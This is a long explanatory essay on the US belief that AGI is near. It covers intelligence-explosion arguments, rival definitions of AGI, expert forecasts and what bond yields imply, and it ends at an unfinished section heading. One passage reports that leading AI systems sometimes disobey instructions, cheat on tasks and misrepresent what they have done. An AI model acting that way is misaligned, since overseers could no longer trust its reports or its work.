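# The US belief that AGI is near: its effect on stocks, data centers and policy, and the intelligence-explosion argument behind it

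## What AGI and an intelligence explosion are, and how expectations enter prices

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, but many people in US technology, finance and government expect it within a few years. Commentators attribute high share prices, data center construction, new AI policy and much public anxiety to that expectation. Checking whether the commentators are right takes care, because people who talk about AGI often make two claims at once.

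The claim that AGI is near is separate from the claim that AI able to do AI research would set off an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines such an explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress", with years of advances arriving in months or less. The analyst Ben Reitzes raised both ideas on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August. He said that self-improving AI was apparently going very well at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading US developers, and that OpenAI thought it could reach AGI by the end of the year, then asked how both developments would affect demand for Nvidia's chips. Combining the two claims may be harmless in a sales forecast, but it is a problem when weighing evidence, because a fact that supports one may have no bearing on the other.

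### Why either claim could be true alone

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce an intelligence explosion. AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. They estimate that once AI can do this work at expert level, with running costs like today's, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Software improvements would matter most at first, because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

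But four things slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and neither grows just because there are more researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest. And some steps take a long time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. If these limits are strong enough, progress could continue at its usual pace or slow down even after machines match people at everything, including AI research. The loop accelerates only if each round of improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next.

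Less intuitively, an intelligence explosion could also begin before AGI exists. Chan and colleagues argue that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows best. A system could therefore be excellent at designing and running training experiments but poor at much of what an office worker does. Such a system would not meet any broad definition of AGI when the acceleration began. It might soon build a successor that did, which would make AGI a result of the explosion rather than its cause. Or the gains might stay narrow for a long time, with superhuman performance in mathematics and computer security well ahead of everything else.

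### From Good's machine to the labs' plans

The two claims were linked from the start. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage in which the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good therefore started from what people now call superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By writing "unquestionably", he also passed over the question at the center of most of the present dispute, which is whether the difficulty of designing the next machine rises by more than the designer's ability.

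Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Ord takes the term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 writing and uses it broadly, including the stage at which people still do almost all of the work, the stage at which they do none, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. A company can therefore truthfully report progress in recursive self-improvement even if no intelligence explosion is likely to follow.

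The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of the process as the effort going into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, so the outcome Good had considered certain came to depend on two quantities. The leading AI companies have since taken up the question, and automating AI research is now one of their stated aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the many people who signed Chan and colleagues' paper, which calls on governments to prepare urgently.

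In some mathematical models, "explosion" has a stricter meaning, that capability rises to infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, so the looser sense, years of progress in months, is the default reading unless a model specifies otherwise.

### One announcement, several definitions

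Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, credits the first use of the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, a graduate student who put it in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology that almost nobody noticed. Shane Legg, who later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term again in the early 2000s for systems that could handle many kinds of problems, unlike the programs of the time, which could each handle only one. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

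On September 6, 2026, two days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang congratulated the company on X and wrote, "AGI has arrived." He also mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia systems used in training and another 400,000 chips on the way, but did not define AGI. *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (Times of Oman, 2026) reproduces the full post.

Times of Oman reports that the model he was praising scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a series of interactive puzzles that require players to work out an unfamiliar environment. When Kahn described those puzzles in March, they had just come out and were still at the frontier of research. Leading models now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. But Chan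 and colleagues report that the best systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve given hours or days. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, Astra succeeded 72.6 percent of the time.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most developed yardstick for AGI. It requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Following a standard psychological model of human intelligence, it divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each counts for 10 percent of the total, and only a total of 100 percent counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both got zero for long-term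 memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model with a zero in one of them cannot score above 90 percent.

Proving that a model meets this standard would take test results with no gaps. The two published totals cannot settle whether Astra meets it, because GPT-5 is a year older than Astra. The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia was still certain that nobody had yet built AGI in this sense, though he called the models "astounding," as he told Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. As evidence, he said that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and that it needed three hours of supervision to succeed.

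Even people who favor defining AGI by comparison with humans disagree about how high to set the standard. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, which Kahn describes, sets a lower standard by comparing an AI with the median of a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates a weak sense of AGI, roughly average human performance, from a full sense that requires expert level or better at nearly every intellectual task without supervision. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That objection is stronger against the word "general" than against the test, which still measures something an employer or an investor might want to know.

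Six months earlier, Huang had accepted a quite different test: whether an AI could do his job, in the sense of starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that Fridman, the host, proposed this test and called it perhaps ridiculous, though press accounts often attribute it to Huang. Huang replied that AGI was here now. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion "and you didn't say forever", so an AI would pass if it built a small app that billions of people briefly used for 50 cents. Even a short-lived valuation would therefore count as proof. He put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September no company that met the test existed, and Roytburg quotes the stock analyst Gil Luria calling it "a hypothetical". Passing the test would also be poor evidence of broad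 ability, because one lucky product might be enough, and by Huang's own estimate AI still could not do the job Fridman had first asked about.

A third standard defined AGI by profit. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the agreement gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, so the companies needed a definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that definition through successive documents. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, the companies had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Whether OpenAI had met this standard could be judged largely from its accounts, though "able to generate" leaves some room for projections. OpenAI was far from the threshold.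 Kahn reports revenue of $13 billion for 2025, $8 billion of cash burned, and no expectation of breaking even before 2030. The threshold measures market power at least as much as intelligence, because a system could match any educated adult and still earn little if competitors sold the same thing.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying any AGI declaration. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause has ended, and the inference is sound, although the announcement never mentions AGI. It seems, then, that no payment between the two companies depended on whether Huang was right when he posted in September.

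Huang himself may not have thought the question mattered much. Eleven days before the post, he had told analysts on Nvidia's call that AGI had already arrived "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, links his claim to his interest in selling chips. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues more generally that a promise too vague to check can keep attracting money and attention for years. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a reading of what AGI's promoters have said and written, and the paper does not measure whether investors put in more money because the term is vague.

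### How a price contains a forecast

Investors can trade on AI without settling what AGI is, but they need a view of future profits and growth. A high test score guarantees neither, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their test score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. Economists therefore often speak of transformative AI, meaning AI of any design that has a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival. Prices can reflect that kind of change through present value.

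A dollar today is worth more than a dollar later, because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into that payment at the going interest rate:

PV = F / (1 + i)ⁿ

Here F is the payment, i the yearly rate and n the number of years. The rate that matters for growth is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. In the United States, investors can read it from inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices.

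A payment of 100 dollars, in today's purchasing power, due in 30 years is worth 41.20 dollars now at a real interest rate of 3 percent, because one dollar grows to about 2.43 dollars over that time. At 10 percent, one dollar grows to about 17.45 dollars, so the same payment is worth 5.73 dollars now, or 86 percent less.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow and build, so lenders can charge higher real interest rates. Halperin's rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates. He says the growth of 5 or 10 percent or more that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk about would mean real rates near 10 percent.

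This is why a bond price contains a forecast. Someone who pays 41.20 dollars for the promise locks in 3 percent a year for three decades and gives up whatever they could earn by lending elsewhere. If investors were confident that rates would soon reach 10 percent and stay there, they would sell, and the price would fall toward 6 dollars. A price that stays near 41 dollars shows that investors, on balance, do not expect such rates.

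A bond's price reflects how likely investors think each outcome is, so even a drastic outcome may move it only a little if they think it unlikely. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that rates jump to 10 percent at once and a 90 percent chance that they stay at 3. The average of the bond's two possible values, weighted by those odds, is about 37.65 dollars, which corresponds to a yield of 3.3 percent. A 10 percent chance of an outcome that would upend the economy has raised the yield by only 31 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can move it as much.

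Share prices are harder to interpret because AI affects them in two opposing ways. A share price is the present value of all the profits investors expect a company to earn for its owners, so higher profits push it up and higher interest rates push it down. In the example above, if the rate rises from 3 percent to 10, a company whose profit arrives in 30 years would need that profit to be about 7.2 times larger to keep its value. Seven extra points of growth a year for 30 years would make an economy larger by roughly the same factor. If Halperin's rule holds, then, a company whose profits only keep pace with an AI boom ends up worth about what it was before, and only companies that take a growing share of the economy gain value. Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the first trading day after Huang's post, but several explanations fit that fall equally well. Halperin told Roytburg that stocks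 are "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". The stock market also left out the most relevant companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had sold shares to the public as of September 2026.

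## Surveys, forecasts and statements: who expects AGI soon

Share prices reflect much besides investors' forecasts about AI, so the simplest way to learn who expects AGI soon is to ask people. Their answers range from 2027 to the next century. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions are worded.

### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, the largest such survey at the time. In 2023 they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a term they used instead of AGI for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast, which assumed that science continues without serious disruption, was a 10 percent chance of reaching that point by 2027 and a 50 percent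 chance by 2047.

They also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. The 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for tasks, so quoting only 2047 leaves out the experts' much later answer to a closely related question. The two dates should be close, because a machine that beats people at every task could do every job. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap, since both questions were about what would be feasible. Perhaps people think of more obstacles when they picture particular jobs than when they picture tasks in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that the surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

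The estimate can also change quickly. In 2022, 738 researchers gave a median date of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median was 2047, 13 years earlier. But a smaller questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 had a median between 2040 and 2050, so the 2023 date was close to what experts had expected a decade before.

Early forecasts do not seem to be peculiar to Americans, at least among researchers. In the 2016 round of the same survey series, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in a median of about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. That comparison is ten years old and leaves out investors and officials, whose expectations supposedly move US markets and policy.

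The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence about timing than it may seem, because a respondent could doubt current approaches and still expect AGI by 2030 from a new one. Developers have also changed their methods since early 2025.

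The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a standing panel of experts about AI's wider effects. In 2025 the median panelist expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". AI could have an effect that large without being AGI, since electricity had one without replacing people at nearly all mental work.

### Forecasts that moved to 2027 and 2028

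Specialists in forecasting were cautious until recently. In a pilot study published in August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, AI experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave it 8 percent. Jack Clark of Anthropic has since given a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. His estimate isn't directly comparable with the other two, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the speed of progress.

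The largest recent shift came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. AI reaches the group's Automated Coder milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

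The group's dates moved slowly at first. In April, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group shortened its dates only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given only even odds of that before 2029. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researchers in the 2023 survey had given a 10 percent chance of reaching a similar milestone by 2027.

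The main reason for the change was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November, so they discarded the simulated futures that did not match the new estimate. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a multiplier of only 1.2 in May.

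Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One assumed that progress would continue at its recent pace without speeding up further. Another extended the trend in how much more work AI company staff say they get done with AI. Most of these methods start from the same recent figures about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and an error in those figures would shift nearly all the dates. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warned that their post, which they published in a hurry, might contain modeling errors, but they doubted that any error would overturn the conclusion.

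Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Other outside researchers had been much more doubtful about such dates. In Redwood Research's late-2025 post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, one safety researcher gave Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance of coming true. That estimate predates the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, so it is a poor guide to what doubters think now.

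Economists who study AI have more often stated conditions than dates. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI's contribution to AI research was not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power, though the contribution appeared to be growing. Two of the nine economists work at METR, which produced the estimate that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. That estimate is compatible with the economists' calculation, because a company can work at twice its old pace without continuing to speed up.

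### How earlier forecasts did

The writer Benjamin Todd, who takes part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has made the broadest recent check of old AI forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares them with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

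Todd had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, the set of research-level mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had forecast 23 percent for the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and models scored 53 percent a year early. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80 percent of the time. It did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

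Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He also misread how test scores rise. On many tests, scores grow by a roughly steady proportion, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, and a low score can soon be followed by a rapid rise.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, although formal validation could take several years. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel gave an 81 percent chance of such a solution by 2040,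 while another quarter gave 30 percent. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7 percent.

Polls about the speed of AI are weak evidence that Americans think AGI is near. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which nearly two thirds of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly. But people can think so without expecting AGI at all, and the groups of ordinary people who made numerical forecasts expected less progress than the experts did.

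Todd's ranking covers a single stretch of fast progress, so ten forecasts that were all too slow likely share a cause and are not ten independent pieces of evidence of bias. A different selection of forecasts also gives a different result. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence cannot establish a success rate, but the one that came true was about a test, while Musk's and Altman's were about general ability and ordinary work.

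The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. At the 65 percent pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid 2029. The group's November forecast is earlier than its record on benchmarks alone would suggest. It depends on the estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

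### Why good benchmark forecasts do not date AGI

Correctly predicting test scores is only limited evidence that someone is right about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a person starts with three possibilities in mind. They give a 30 percent chance that test scores rise fast and AGI arrives by 2028, a 30 percent chance that scores rise just as fast but AGI takes until 2040 or later, and a 40 percent chance that scores rise slowly and AGI is far off. If scores then rise fast, the third possibility is ruled out and the first two are each 50 percent likely.

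Two years of rapid gains rule out the third view and leave the first two at 50 percent each. The gains make AGI by 2028 more likely, but further high scores would not change the odds between the two remaining views, because high scores are expected under both. Telling them apart requires evidence that would be different under each view, such as whether AI can keep learning on the job. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for this ability in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

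Revenue has the same weakness, because customers will pay for a system that writes good code whether or not it can do everything else. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic had about $65 billion, according to Todd. Revenue was thus well ahead of the scenario, while the group's overall measure of progress was behind it.

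Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects lag behind its capabilities, because building products and changing how organizations operate is slow. In 2025 many people found GPT-5 disappointing and took this as support for their view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that these people had probably misunderstood the thesis, which does not depend on whether one model disappoints. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute it. However, their argument applies better to the economy than to AGI itself, because a company could build a system that matches people at everything and still wait years for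 customers to reorganize around it.

### The charge that AGI is a sales pitch

Confident dates for AGI are common even though the evidence leaves the date open, and commercial incentives may be one reason. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment. Their method requires ever more data and computing power, and they can use the prospect of a machine that solves every problem to justify almost any present expense or harm. The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people are not set up to solve climate change together anyway. It also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a program for general advances in AI that failed by its own standards.

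Belsunces Gonçalves argues that such a promise might survive repeated disappointment because the technology's uses are vague. After a failure, its promoters can rename the goal or change direction, which is harder when a technology has a narrow purpose, as insulin does. Venture capital also suits distant promises, because investors accept years of losses for a small chance of an enormous gain. Altman was a venture capitalist, so the people making the promise and the people funding it partly overlap.

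In July 2025 Schmidt predicted that AI would soon solve major open problems in mathematics. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including the Millennium Prize problem. The institute uses Schmidt as an example of a self-serving promoter, but he was right about this, and Marcus, who had less to gain, was wrong. A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

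The charge that belief in early AGI is mainly salesmanship can be tested. If it were true, people with nothing to sell should expect AGI later and stick to those dates. Superforecasters did predict slower progress, but many of their forecasts proved too slow. The AI Futures Project and Sentinel, neither of which sells AI, have moved their dates earlier.

Some of the same people also want development to slow down. In July the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support ways of pacing that work. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe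 also advertise AI as all-powerful and so help the industry. That may be true of vague warnings, but it is harder to believe of a request to wait until 2040, because the delay would postpone the income that is supposed to repay investors.

The outside forecasters are not fully independent, though. The November update drew on Anthropic's published chart of automated research tasks and on staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them. If those sources overstate AI's abilities, even forecasters with no financial stake would predict dates that are too early.

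## Bond yields: what lenders appear to expect

Economists have searched the bond market for signs that lenders expect transformative AI. People who lend to the US government for 30 years can lose a lot of money if they misjudge economic growth, while forecasters who are wrong about AGI lose little besides their reputation. Treasury bonds suit this search because their payments do not depend on any company's profits. Their prices mostly reflect how investors value future money, along with expected inflation and the government's finances.

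### How growth and extinction enter the interest rate

Consider someone deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year. They give up whatever the dollar would buy today and get 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. People keep lending until the last dollar is worth the same to them either way:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × β × (1 − δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

C₀ and C₁ are what the lender spends this year and next, and u′(C) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar when spending is C. β is slightly below 1 because people are impatient. δ is the chance that the lender will not be alive to use the money. E means the average over the possible levels of next year's spending.

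Economists often assume that u′(C) = 1 / C^γ. If γ is 1, someone who spends twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If γ is 2, they value it a quarter as much. γ therefore measures aversion to uneven consumption: the higher it is, the more a person who expects to be rich later wants to spend now. When spending is certain to grow at a rate g, the equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + g)^γ / (β(1 − δ))

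and for small yearly rates this is close to

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is the yearly rate of impatience that corresponds to β. Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because an extra dollar helps more in a bad year than in a good one, and people who are unsure save as a precaution. If growth varies around its average g in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the full rule is

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

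Suppose impatience is 1 percent a year, with no risk of extinction and no uncertainty. If γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. Halperin's rule of thumb, that each point of growth adds a point of interest, assumes this value of γ. If γ is 2, the same growth rates give 5 and 21 percent. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds one point to the rate. Ordinary uncertainty about growth, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a point when γ is 2. A standard deviation of 10 points, which is closer to our real ignorance about AI, lowers it by two points.

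In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) derive a version for interest rates in distant years, in which the uncertainty term grows with the horizon because a mistake about long-run growth compounds. They also point out that an economy so rich that everyone could have anything would affect bonds just as extinction would, since money would be useless in both cases. An observer therefore cannot tell from a high interest rate whether lenders expect abundance or extinction.

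### The argument from low rates

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates should rise if people expect transformative AI, whether they think it will stay under human control and make them much richer or escape control and perhaps kill them. Either prospect gives them less reason to save. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023. The paper concludes that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The efficient market hypothesis (the EMH of the title) holds that prices already reflect what investors know, so anyone who accepts it has to choose the first conclusion.

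Both conclusions imply that lenders as a group did not expect transformative AI soon. They may have been wrong. Most superforecasters and AI experts underestimated AI progress, which is a reason not to assume that bond investors knew better.

The argument depends on growth raising interest rates in practice, and older studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and his coauthors have since developed the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Its 2026 version, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, compares countries and finds that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect more growth and where growth turns out higher. The earlier studies mostly used short-term rates or other measures of inflation. But the paper's data cover only ordinary growth, because no country has grown in the way that AGI might make possible.

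Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The rule assumes that a richer person gets less from each extra dollar, which is reasonable if they are buying more of the same goods, but new goods could change that. In the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one participant suggests that AI might lengthen lives, and a dollar that buys extra years could be worth more to a rich person than a dollar is worth now. People who expected this would save for it, so interest rates could stay low. The objection is sound in principle, but it requires lenders to expect that AI will deliver such goods and that they will be expensive.

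### Why real rates have risen since 2021

Real interest rates are no longer low. The yield on 10-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds was about minus 1 percent in late 2021. On December 2, 2026, it was 2.91 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real yield, which was slightly below zero in late 2021, passed 3 percent in August, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026).

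More than half of the increase in the 10-year yield happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates from near zero to bring down inflation. The increase is therefore weak evidence that lenders have come to expect AGI. Under the rule, with impatience at 1 percent and γ at 1, the present real rate of 2.91 percent corresponds to growth of about 1.9 percent a year, which is unremarkable.

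The increase during 2026 is harder to explain. The ordinary 10-year yield was about 4.3 percent early in the year and briefly exceeded 5.3 percent in October. Expected inflation barely changed, so nearly all of the rise was in real yields. *What is Driving Up Yields?* (Clark Center Forum, 2026) reports a poll of finance experts on whether worse government finances had contributed substantially to higher yields across advanced economies. Weighted by their confidence, 31 percent strongly agreed and another 50 percent agreed, though many added that other factors also mattered. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) adds that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasury bonds, which would raise yields even if growth expectations had not changed.

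AI companies have also been borrowing heavily. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real yields in more than a decade to the combined bond sales of AI companies and governments. 金融界 reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government's deficit for the year was heading for about $1.9 trillion. In February the Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI companies could add up to an eighth as much long-term debt to the market as the Treasury. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) cites analysts who attributed May's jump in 30-year yields partly to AI borrowing, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. But an analysis that Advisor Perspectives (2026)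 published in June called AI's role "overstated" and found that the extra borrowing had mainly raised the rates AI companies pay on their own long-term bonds.

The economist Robin Brooks has argued most insistently that deficits are pushing up long-term yields. In August, he based this on US saving and investment data (Brooks (2026), *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*). When AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections in early November, he reasoned that long-term yields should fall too if AI had been pushing them up. Two-year and 10-year yields did fall that week, but the 10-year rate starting ten years from now did not (Brooks (2026), *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*). An expected AI boom should affect that distant rate most clearly, so the result counts against expected AGI as a cause, as well as against AI borrowing, though one week is limited evidence. In October,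 AI shares had also fallen, and the 10-year yield dropped from above 5.3 percent to 5.1 percent as investors moved into bonds.

Some evidence points the other way. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three statistical models that split the 10-year yield into the short-term rates investors expect and the extra return they want for long-term lending. Expected short-term rates accounted for much of the 2026 increase. Fear of deficits would more naturally raise the extra return, while belief in faster growth would raise expected short-term rates. But those rates would also rise if investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep rates high to fight inflation, and the models cannot separate this from growth.

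Even if AI borrowing explained the whole increase in yields, that would be weak evidence of what lenders expect from AI. The borrowers may believe in AGI, but a pension fund that considers AI an ordinary technology will still lend to Meta if it expects to be repaid. It will also want a higher yield when Meta and the Treasury are both selling more bonds.

### Yields around the release of new models

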